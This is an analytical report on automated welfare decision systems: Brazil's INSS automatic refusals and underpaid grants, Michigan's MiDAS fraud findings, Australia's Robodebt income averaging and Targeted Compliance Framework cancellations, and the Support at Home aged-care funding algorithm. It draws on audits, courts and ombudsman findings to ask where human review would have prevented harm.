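The press generally calls the system AI, as do Nicolás and Sampaio. In 2019 Dataprev, the state company that builds INSS's software, announced a system called Isaac, which it said used machine learning and could read scanned documents. Nicolás and Sampaio found that INSS and Dataprev had since stopped using the name and that it didn't appear in the audits. They asked INSS for details under Brazil's access to information law, but INSS refused, citing security. They therefore based their statement that predictive algorithms decide claims on what INSS and Dataprev have published about the system, not on an inspection of it.

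The audits describe a system that applies written rules. A 2022 INSS order defines automation as the use of predefined rules, and Workflow runs a script when a claim matches a scenario. The order also mentions a component called STD, which uses machine learning to group similar pending claims and identify new scenarios. Machine learning may therefore help produce the rules that Workflow applies, just as it helps produce those for Canadian visitor visas.

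CGU left STD out of its audit because INSS was only beginning to introduce it, so the large increase in refusals in 2022 probably came from rules that people wrote. It is unclear how much STD has contributed to refusals since then. In October 2025, INSS's auditors counted 536 active scenarios for the six benefits they examined. The department responsible had no document describing them all, and the database gave only a code and a name for each, although an INSS spokesperson had said that automation "follows clear rules and regulations" (Katsha (2025), in *Brazil’s AI-Powered Social Security App Is Denying Welfare*, summarising an investigation by the news site Rest of World).

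### Grants and refusals since 2021

INSS decided 2% of claims automatically in January 2021 and 45% in December 2022, according to Nicolás and Sampaio. They put the share at 17% for 2022 as a whole and 36% for 2023. INSS aimed to reach 55% by the end of 2025.

The table shows CGU's figures for five major benefits, with the percentages recalculated to one decimal place.

| Who or what decided | Granted | Refused | Share refused |
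|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2021 | 1,713,991 | 1,929,521 | 53.0% |
| Software, 2021 | 285,989 | 204,275 | 41.7% |
| Staff, 2022 | 2,003,675 | 2,076,402 | 50.9% |
| Software, 2022 | 455,829 | 869,558 | 65.6% |

CGU suggests that the software may have taken over some refusals that staff would otherwise have made. This is probably true, but it can't explain the whole increase, because the refusal rate for staff and software together also rose, from 51.6% to 54.5%. At the 2021 rate, INSS would have refused about 155,000 fewer claims in 2022. Changes in who was claiming may explain some of the difference.

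The overall refusal rate seems to have fallen back since then. O Popular's *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho* (2026) reports that INSS granted an average of 683,800 benefits a month from January to May 2026 and refused 668,600. In 2021 it granted 396,300 a month and refused 401,500. It therefore refused about half of claims in both periods, but many more claims a month in 2026. These figures include decisions made by staff.

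Some of the growth in 2022 came from individual scenarios. In August that year, INSS began to refuse maternity pay automatically if the applicant answered "no" when asked whether she had been away from paid work since the start of her leave. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and software made 51,883 of them. CGU thought some women had misread the question as asking whether they had left their jobs for good. The software refused claims on the basis of the answer alone, whereas staff had rarely refused anyone on this ground, probably because it is difficult to prove that somebody kept working.

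INSS later reworded the question, but in 2025 a "no" still led to immediate refusal without a check of the register. INSS's auditors found two such refusals in their sample of maternity claims. According to the register, both women had been off work. Staff approved one woman when she claimed again, while the other was ineligible for a different reason.

The other large group was people claiming disability benefit who appeared to have a job. In 2022, software refused 120,220 of them because they had an "open" employment record or had reported some paid work to the register of low-income families. But the CNIS often has no end date for jobs that finished long ago. At the end of December, the government ruled that reported work alone did not justify a refusal. The following month, software refused only 28 people on this ground.

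INSS had few people who could have noticed such problems early. CGU found that only two permanent employees, out of a total staff of 19,510, worked directly on automatic granting. Staff elsewhere could use a form to report errors, but one person handled all the reports and didn't review them regularly.

### Error rates for staff and software

The Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), the federal audit court, found that 13.2% of the refusals staff made in 2023 were wrong, compared with 10.94% of those software made between January and May 2024. These are percentages of refused claims, not of all claims, as the court's wording in Correio da Manhã (2025) makes clear. Folhapress, a Brazilian news agency, instead reported that INSS wrongly refused one in ten claims. The figures don't cover mistaken grants. The court also left out several kinds of benefit, including those for incapacity and those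 for poor elderly or disabled people.

The figures don't establish that the software was more accurate than staff. They come from different periods, and INSS can change its rules at any time. The software also decides claims that fit a known pattern, while staff get those with complicated documents, such as claims involving hazardous work. Staff would probably make more mistakes on these than the software makes on its own claims, even if they were better at every kind of case.

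Error rates among refusals can also mislead when one side refuses more often. Software could have a lower rate than staff and still wrongly refuse a larger share of claimants. For example, if the court's error rates applied to the 2022 refusal rates in the table, staff would wrongly refuse 6.7 of every 100 claimants and software 7.2. This is only an illustration, because the years and benefits don't match.

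The court found that a further 28.64% of the automatic refusals contained inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong result. If one in twelve of those refusals was wrong, the software's error rate would be slightly higher than the staff's 13.2%. Some staff refusals may have had similar problems.

Automation may have raised the staff's error rate by leaving them with harder cases. The court warned of this effect and told INSS to review its productivity targets, which determine part of employees' pay. Folhapress reports that 73% of employees agreed that their workload made it harder to keep up with changes in the law. When they needed technical advice, many asked colleagues in a WhatsApp group because it was quicker than official channels. If software outperformed these employees by two percentage points, that would not show that it is better than an official with enough time and training.

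INSS replied that it gets about 92% of its decisions right, based on a review of nearly 30,000 cases. That figure is probably weak evidence of the software's accuracy, because the review programme did not properly cover automatic decisions when CGU examined it in 2023, and INSS was still preparing a pilot to check them in 2025. INSS (2026) told the news agency Agência Pública in writing that its "conformity index" was 84% in 2025, but that index may not measure the same thing.

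Appeal rates don't settle the question either. CGU's figures imply that people appealed against 5.8% of the automatic refusals made in 2022 and 7.2% of those made by staff. The automatic refusals may have been correct more often, or people who struggle with an app may also be less likely to appeal. For a fair comparison, INSS could run a blind check like Canada's on a random sample of the claims its software can decide, and have independent reviewers assess the software's decisions and the staff's.

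### Who is harmed by automatic refusals

INSS's auditors examined 261 automatic refusals from the first half of 2025. Of these, 110 (42%) depended on an answer that conflicted with the applicant's documents or official records. The auditors thought the software could have requested documents, referred the claim to staff or in some cases granted it, although not all of the applicants were entitled to a benefit.

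Many errors came from people applying on behalf of someone else. In one case, a representative claimed a survivor's pension for an 11-year-old whose parent had died. The representative apparently answered the question "What is your relationship to the deceased?" for themselves rather than for the child, choosing "child over 21". The software refused the claim, although the child's age was in the system. In another case, someone had answered that a one-year-old was legally emancipated.

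Other applicants said they had no documents proving they had lived with the deceased as a couple, but then attached some. The software didn't read the documents or send them to anyone who could. Some refusal letters nevertheless said that the documents did not prove the relationship, which would lead applicants to believe somebody had considered the documents.

The application form for a pension for children with congenital Zika syndrome was even worse. It asked applicants whether they had "opted for B60", without explaining that B60 was INSS's code for the pension they were applying for. In 24 of the 36 refusals that the auditors sampled, the applicant had answered no. The refusal letters gave no reason. Software refused 541 of the 563 claims it decided for this benefit.

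Of the 261 people in the main sample, 78 claimed again and 15 eventually had the refusal reversed, in every case by staff. The true number of wrong refusals may be higher, since most people did not reapply. In 241 cases, the file lacked records that INSS is supposed to include, so the applicant would have found it difficult to work out what had gone wrong.

Rural workers have particular trouble with records. A small farmer or fisher can declare her own years of work, and INSS checks them against government databases. If the databases neither confirm nor contradict a period, INSS's rules require staff to look at her documents. The auditors found nine claims that the software had refused without this step. One applicant had declared rural work since 1985, but the software confirmed only eight and a half years of it. Proof of the remaining period would have brought the total to 28 years, enough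 for a pension.

INSS says automatic analysis uses the same criteria as staff and produces the same result. But in these nine cases it refused claims without first asking for evidence, a step staff would have been expected to take.

According to Katsha, INSS refused benefits to nearly 34,300 rural workers in January 2025, down from around 53,400 a year earlier. These figures include correct refusals as well as wrong ones, so the fall doesn't show that the system became more accurate. A representative of the national farm workers' confederation said that several families may work land that belongs to one person, which requires extra paperwork and is hard to enter in an app. Nearly 15% of rural people were illiterate in 2022, about three times the urban rate.

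Older and poorer people also have less experience with online services. In a survey cited by Nicolás and Sampaio, only 19% of people over 60 had used a digital service for workers' rights or social security in the past year, compared with 33% of all respondents. Low-paid workers often have many employers over their lives, and each one may leave out a date or misspell a name. An earlier TCU audit found more than 24 million entries for individuals in the register that were incomplete, invalid or inconsistent. A claimant can correct a missing date if an official asks her about it, but if software refuses her claim immediately, she has to find the problem herself.

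### Grants for less than the full amount

In June 2026, the TCU ruled on another audit, of the system that grants benefits automatically. A summary by the Brazilian training company JML, *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026), reports that the system counts only data classed as valid and leaves out anything with an unresolved problem. A person with enough confirmed years to qualify may therefore receive a smaller monthly pension than she is owed, without learning that correcting an old record would increase it.

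Automatic approval can harm a claimant when the software also sets the amount, because a pensioner whose payment is too low may never find out, whereas a person who is refused knows it. The case made in New Zealand and Canada for letting software approve but not refuse depends on approvals being harmless, so it fails in this situation. INSS's auditors found that in 50 of the 60 automatic pension grants they checked, the monthly amount differed from the one the applicant had seen when claiming. CGU had warned about underpayment in 2023 and in an earlier audit.

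The court gave INSS up to 180 days, until about December 2026, to change the process. INSS must pay claimants the undisputed amount and formally notify them of any problems in their records that could increase it if corrected. Claimants would still get a fast automatic grant, but without having to give up the rest of their claim. The court also found that automation had only partly achieved its aims of shortening queues and waiting times, and that progress towards a target of granting 50% of benefits automatically had stalled. INSS finished moving to newer software in 2026, but the court did not yet have enough evidence that this had improved performance.

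## Michigan and Australia: penalties imposed on benefit claimants by computer

INSS uses software to reject applications for benefits. Agencies in Michigan and Australia have used software to demand repayment of benefits, fine claimants, and stop payments that people were living on. They did this in three programmes that used rules written by hand, so machine learning did not cause the results.

### Michigan: fraud by default

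Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. According to FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, the system decided both whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. The news site Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed it to operate without human oversight.

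MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether she had deliberately given false information to get benefits. She had ten days to reply. Many people never saw the questions, because the software was reviewing old claims and posted the questionnaires to online accounts that the claimants no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply, the software recorded a finding of fraud, and the agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. FOX 17 reported that the agency had fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars.

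A mismatch in the records may mean that a claimant was overpaid, or only that an employer entered the wrong week. Fraud, the software's most serious finding, also requires an intention to deceive. Failing to answer a message is not evidence of that intention, so the software made this finding about the claimants on whom it had the least information.

Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that some records were also missing or corrupt after the agency moved its data into MiDAS. By the spring of 2014, claimants were showing judges documents, already sent to the agency, that disproved the accusations. That July, a judge dismissed one fraud allegation and wrote that the notice was an error caused by MiDAS, but the automated findings continued for another year.

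Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system made 40,195 findings of fraud with no staff involvement. The often quoted error rate of 93% comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 of these findings and overturned 20,965. When the agency finished its review in 2017, it had overturned about 85% of all 40,195. Neither percentage covers the system's ordinary decisions about who qualified for benefits. Some people cleared of fraud may still have owed money, since a person can be overpaid because of an honest mistake. Bridge Michigan writes that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, but that seems to be the number of automated findings, including those that stood.

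Claimants could appeal, but the queue for a hearing peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit covered by FOX 17 (2016). Judges sided with the agency in only 21% of the cases that did not involve fraud. This suggests that its decisions outside fraud cases were often wrong too, although people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. One advocate complained that people took time off work for fraud hearings, and attorneys and advocates travelled to them, only for the case to be dismissed when they arrived.

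A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that claimants could sue agency officials for taking their money without a fair process. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could also seek damages from the state. Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in autumn 2022 to settle a class action.

### Robodebt: a year's income spread over every fortnight

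Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government could charge people with debts without accusing them of fraud. The debts often existed only because of how the software calculated them.

For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit claimants declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. Staff picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies. They checked each file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer for more specific payment records. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces part of the official inquiry's report, the department replaced this process with one in which it sent the claimant her employer's figure and told her to go online and explain it. If she didn't reply, or couldn't provide details that the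 department accepted, the software divided the figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and calculated what she should have received. It did the same if she confirmed that the figure was right, and the department didn't warn people how it would use that answer.

This is called income averaging. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from January to June, correctly declaring that she has no income. Australia's financial year begins in July, so her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. For simplicity, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight.

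| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over the 13 fortnights from January to June, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,200. The department also added a 10% penalty, so she would get a bill for A$5,720 when she owed nothing.

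If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hidden it, she really would have owed the A$5,200. Her employer would have reported the same A$26,000 in both cases, so nobody could tell an honest claimant from a dishonest one by the annual figure alone. The software would have got her case right if the employer had given July to December as the dates of her job, but employers didn't have to give a period shorter than the financial year. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, points out in The Conversation that averaging worked especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

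Averaging was also against the law. The Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required.

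Averaging did so much damage because the department had also reversed the burden of proof. Staff used to find out whether a debt existed, but now claimants had to show that it didn't, for periods going back up to five years, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Staff left their phone number off the letters to force people to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have expected to base most of its debts on averages. There was even less evidence for the penalty, which required proof that the claimant had failed to report a change in income, something an average can't show.

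In September 2016, the department went from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff used to review in a year. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 when it announced the release of the inquiry's report (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

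Individual appeals did little to stop the scheme. External tribunals corrected 0.05% of robodebts, according to Terry Carney (2023) in *The Automated Welfare State*. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government announced that November that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages, and in 2020 it decided to reduce all debts that relied on them to zero.

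The court approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021, and the government consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024 and won a further A$475 million, which the court approved in June 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). The package of measures that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

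### The Targeted Compliance Framework: a discretion missing from the software

Robodebt was unlawful from the start. Automatic cancellations under another Australian programme, the Targeted Compliance Framework, became unlawful in April 2022, when Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on cancelling payments.

Since 2018, the framework has penalised unemployed people who fail to do required tasks such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. For most job seekers, contractors that help people find work set the tasks and record demerits. Someone with enough demerits enters a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person goes at least four weeks without it and has to apply again.

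Before the cancellation, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official accepts an excuse, the payment continues. Otherwise, the official records the failure and the computer immediately cancels the payment.

This matched the law until 2022, because the statute required cancellation whenever there was no reasonable excuse. The amendment allowed officials to decide against cancelling. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. Officials therefore had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was appropriate. The agencies didn't change the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official found no reasonable excuse, before the official had made the second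 decision.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the software cancelled payments without this second decision and that the officials did not consider the question either. The cancellations were contrary to law. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that they continued until July 2024 and that there were 985, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

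These don't count as fully automated decisions, because an official had looked at each case. The official made a partial determination and software finished the case, the reverse of the process for Canada's visitor visas. The official's involvement didn't help, because nobody had asked that official whether the payment should stop.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which is responsible for the framework, had itself given the instructions for the amendment. Its policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and its lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had changed nothing. The explanatory memorandum partly supported this view, but it also said that officials would be able to choose not to cancel a payment when cancelling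 was not appropriate. The Ombudsman considered the new discretion very broad.

An omission of this kind is hard to find by testing software. Robodebt produced demands that people could recognise as absurd, but this system worked as its designers had intended in 2018. Every cancellation followed a recorded failure for which an official had accepted no excuse. To find the fault, a tester would have had to reread the statute and look for the step where somebody decided whether to cancel. Neither agency's quality checks found the omission.

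Programmers also cannot easily add a discretion to the code. They could write exceptions for people who turn up later the same day, are ill or have been bereaved, but a fixed list would miss circumstances nobody had foreseen, which are one reason to give an official a choice. Carney warns that an agency that automates discretionary decisions may fail to exercise the discretion lawfully. The Ombudsman says the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one. The simplest remedy would be for the software to wait until an official has recorded whether to cancel and why.

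### Repayments and the return of penalties

The Ombudsman found a significant delay between the department's discovery of the error and the pause in cancellations. According to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, the Ombudsman thought the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. The department did not announce the pause until February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still warning in a letter of a cancellation that could no longer happen.

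By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The department paid only people it thought would have kept their benefit if an official had exercised the discretion. Anyone it turned down had to send in more information, and anyone with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing, had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman found this unfair because people had to produce old evidence to correct the government's mistake. Claimants had faced much the same demand under Robodebt.

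The problems extended beyond these 964 people. In March 2025, the welfare group ACOSS said that newly announced failures in the framework had affected more than 10,000 people. Deloitte completed a review that June. It found that the computer system's logic did not match the framework's policy and legislative intent, and it could give no assurance about the decisions the system produced.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since begun to restore the penalties. It says that on 26 October 2026 it resumed cancelling payments to people who fail to re-engage with the service within four weeks of a suspension, and suspending payments to people who refuse work. It also started inviting more people to claim compensation that month. Cancellations for persistent failures are still on hold and are due to return in early 2027. The department's secretary, Duggan, says in *Update on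 work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the government has committed to human involvement in key parts of these decisions. In 2022, Parliament required the department to make safeguards for people using its digital services, and the department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026.

### Whether a human reviewer would have prevented the harm

The Royal Commission wrote that automation in Robodebt, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", in a passage quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The commission also recommended a body to monitor automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

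But in 2015, before the online system opened, staff were already running a version of Robodebt by hand, raising debts from the same annual figures when claimants didn't respond. A reviewer told to average the income will reach the same false debt as the software, only more slowly. The older process protected claimants better because officers had to look for evidence and could ask an employer what it had paid in each period. A reviewer could have prevented the harm only if the department had also kept the duty to look for evidence. Australia's aged care assessors are in a similar position because they can't change the funding result an algorithm gives them.

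The Michigan agency also re-examined 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong, about half the error rate of the findings MiDAS made alone. Staff may have had easier cases, so their involvement doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference. Even with staff involved, a process that wrongly accuses people of fraud almost half the time is indefensible.

The best evidence that judgement would have helped comes from the Targeted Compliance Framework. When the department reviewed the 964 people's cases and asked what an official exercising the discretion should have done, it recommended immediate compensation 651 times. By the department's own assessment, about two-thirds of the people should have kept their payments. The reviewers, working in 2025 under the Ombudsman's scrutiny, may have been more generous than a busy official would have been in 2023.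 They were also answering a question that the officials had never considered.

Officials also need information about claimants. The Ombudsman observed interviews at Services Australia and found that contractors supplied only minimal, generic background, so the outcome depended mostly on how well job seekers could explain their circumstances to a stranger. In one quarter of 2024, 61% of decisions that a job seeker was not capable of meeting the requirements relied on information the job seeker had only just disclosed. Even with legal discretion, an official who had so little information might still have cancelled many of these payments.

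Proper review would also have limited the number of debts. Robodebt's first phase covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and the department's staff would have needed 43 years to work through them at 20,000 files a year. The Royal Commission thought the files staff had already reviewed probably accounted for most of the money people actually owed for those years. The department could pursue the remaining files only by asking claimants to do the checking, and its projected savings depended on their doing so.

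## Australia: aged care funding that assessors cannot change

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the amount of government-funded care that an older Australian can receive at home. A trained assessor interviews the person, and a delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves the result. Neither may change the funding level, even if both are sure it is wrong. The law itself denies them that choice, whereas in the Targeted Compliance Framework, Parliament had given officials a choice that they missed because nobody changed the software.

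The programme, Support at Home, pays towards services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, one of its aims is to help more people stay at home instead of moving into residential care. The programme has eight levels of ongoing funding.

The algorithm can also place someone in a separate scheme for people who need less help, or find them ineligible for any ongoing home support. A second algorithm sets each person's priority in the queue. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026, and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help.

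### How the tool reaches a result

The government contracts out the interviews under five-year contracts awarded in December 2024 and worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO). An assessor visits or telephones the older person, asks about her health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The form contains 11 clinically validated tests, which the assessor uses as needed.

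Emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe what happens next. The classification algorithm first identifies what the person can do for herself. It then takes into account how well she is already getting the help she needs, for example from a daughter who lives nearby, and finally any "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

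The tool combines written rules with a statistical component, although the audit office calls it a rules-based algorithm and the department describes it as guided by a set of rules. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which are binding legislation made under the Aged Care Act, set out the first two stages. An official explained in one of the released emails that the third stage consists of regression equations, which the Rules do not specify. Regression derives its weights from data, as it did in New Zealand's model for injury claims, and the department says it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments. Few people would call the tool AI, but a claimant who wanted to check her result against the law could follow only the first two stages.

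### What the delegate decides

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, a human delegate formally approves access to funded services (section 65) and decides the level (section 78). But the Act requires the delegate to follow the criteria in the Rules. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, section 81-10 of the Rules does not allow the delegate to approve any ongoing level other than the one the algorithm produced.

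| Part of the assessment | Who or what settles it | Can the assessor or delegate depart from the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers entered in the form | Assessor | The tool has no say |
| Ongoing home support: eligibility and funding level | Classification algorithm | No |
| Priority in the queue | Priority algorithm | No |
| End-of-life, restorative and transition care | Assessor and delegate | Yes |
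| Residential care | Assessor and delegate | Yes, if they are not also recommending ongoing home support |
| Support plan | Assessor, with the older person | Yes, within the limits set by the result |

At launch, the software still had an override function, which prompted the assessor for a reason. In its guidance, the department told assessors not to use it to change someone's level, for example from 3 to 4. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the organisations it had contracted, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted. Assessors were therefore bound by the law and the contracts, since the software would have let them change the result.

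The output is binding, but the decision is not fully automated, because an assessor has spoken to the person and a delegate has approved the result. If the assessor has entered something wrongly, the delegate can ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision. This does not help a person whose answers are right but whose funding is still too low for her needs.

At a Senate hearing on the tool, the independent senator David Pocock asked the department what the assessors were for if they could not override it. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the hearing was told, in effect, that they are there to run the algorithm. But assessors also have to judge whether the answers they are given are accurate. An old man with early dementia, for example, may insist that he cooks every day when his fridge is empty. The department says that assessors use their clinical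 judgement to complete the form. The arrangement is still odd, because the government trusts an assessor's judgement on each question but not on the result.

### How the override disappeared

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override. According to The Medical Republic, it emerged at the Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year and a half before the programme started.

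Assessors learned the details much later. Emails released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing show that officials were still discussing example scenarios for the guidance in the second half of October 2025. Less than two weeks before the launch, one official wrote that some draft instructions still ran into "the authority issue", apparently meaning that staff would lack the legal power to carry them out. The department published the new manual on 31 October, the day before the programme began. It described the change as a clarification, but in talking points for its calls to assessment organisations, it said that overrides were "now limited" to certain kinds of care.

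The early plans for the tool left the role of people open. In 2023 the department ran a three-month trial that collected 22,002 assessments, and it hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and would use the results to help decide how far a human decision-maker kept final responsibility. It thought it prudent to run a classification system for a time without letting it affect funding. The review did not cover whether the model would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

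The review also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. These gaps make it harder to estimate how much depression, incontinence and cognitive impairment add to a person's needs.

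The department has since had far more data. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. But if the hearing's account of the timing is right, the government decided to remove the override before assessors carried out any of them.

Liao also reports that another Senate hearing revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout, and that the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt because clinical assessors have to give the algorithm's answer even when they disagree with it. Open Forum notes that an expert who helped design the system is unhappy with it. The department had expected assessors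 to object, and its briefing notes included an answer for those who complained that it was removing their clinical judgement.

### The argument from consistency

The department restricts assessors so that people with similar characteristics and needs receive the same funding. This is a serious argument, because assessors work for many organisations across a large country. If each could raise a person's level, funding would depend partly on which assessor visited, and families who know how to argue would probably gain most. When money is limited, a higher level for one person can also mean a longer wait for somebody else.

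The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has defended the reforms by saying that A$4 billion was wrongly allocated under the previous system. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* accepts that this may be true, but argues that correcting allocation errors is not the same as building a system that older people can understand and challenge. The figure also doesn't show how much of the error came from assessors' discretion, which one would need to know to justify removing that discretion.

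The algorithm assigns the same funding level whenever the answers are the same. If two assessors would score the same woman's mobility differently, that difference will carry through to her funding. The department could measure this by sending two assessors separately to the same few hundred people and comparing the resulting funding levels. Until it publishes a comparison like this, the claim that similar people receive similar funding is partly an assumption.

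Treating people alike is also a mistake if the form leaves out a relevant difference between them. Two people may need the same help today, but one may have a disease that will paralyse her within months. In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly rated their cases as less urgent than they were. The pathway fixed the problem only for that diagnosis. An assessor with the power to override the tool could have dealt with each of those cases as it came up, and could do the same for other diseases the form doesn't account for.

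The restriction still leaves assessors some discretion. An assessor who thinks a result is too low can go back to the form and reconsider a borderline answer. She may have a legitimate reason to change it, but she may also be tempted to choose whichever answer gives the level she thinks is right, and there may be no record of her reason. If assessors could instead override the result with a written reason, the department could audit those reasons and use them to improve the algorithm.

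Research on other algorithms gives some reason to doubt that assessors would use an override well. But the department could let them change the result, require a reason, and have a second clinician check a sample. It already accepts overrides for end-of-life and residential care, where fairness between people surely matters as much.

Head Topics reports that Rebekha Sharkie MP, citing an industry body, said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year while providers had room for 30,000 more people. Rae blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity. If Sharkie is right, the argument from scarcity is weaker, because giving one person more care does not necessarily leave less for others, at least in the short run.

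### What the review requests can show

A person who disagrees with their classification has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing for a review. Liao reports 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
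| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |

The department changed 132 of the 224 decisions it either affirmed or altered, or 59%. If assessors kept to the pace of 2024–25, they would have completed more than 110,000 assessments in the seven months to June, and the department would have changed about one in a thousand. Critics of the tool could cite the first figure and defenders the second, but neither measures the tool's error rate.

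The 59% comes from people who thought their result was wrong and pursued the matter to the end, so it is probably much higher than the rate among everyone else. The one in a thousand leaves out everyone who never asked. Some of them were satisfied, but others may have been too ill to write a letter or not known what level someone in their condition should get. The people behind the 215 withdrawals may have accepted the result, given up, or moved into a nursing home.

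It is also unclear what a review can correct. If the Rules bind the reviewer as they bind the delegate, the reviewer can fix a wrong answer or a misapplied condition, but has to affirm a clinically wrong result if it follows correctly from the answers. Those affirmed decisions would then count as successes for the tool, although they are the cases that worry assessors most. Some changed decisions may also not reflect errors by the tool, because the department may have relied on medical evidence that nobody had at the interview.

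The increase in requests is more informative. If the 989 requests came in by early June, the monthly average rose from about 14 to about 140. Publicity may explain some of the increase, but the increase is still good evidence that many more people are unhappy with their results. Healthed mentions media reports that the new system placed some people at lower funding levels than before even though their needs had increased.

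### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had also examined the Targeted Compliance Framework, opened an investigation into the automated assessments in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) said that features of the programme, including flaws in the tool, long waits and the structure of co-payments, were too often accelerating older people's decline.

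The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found in a report published on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. In remarks quoted by Orange City Life, he said that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. He added that the department had failed to understand important parts of the law it had drawn up, and might still not understand them. This is damaging because the department's case rests on consistency and on having followed clear legal advice.

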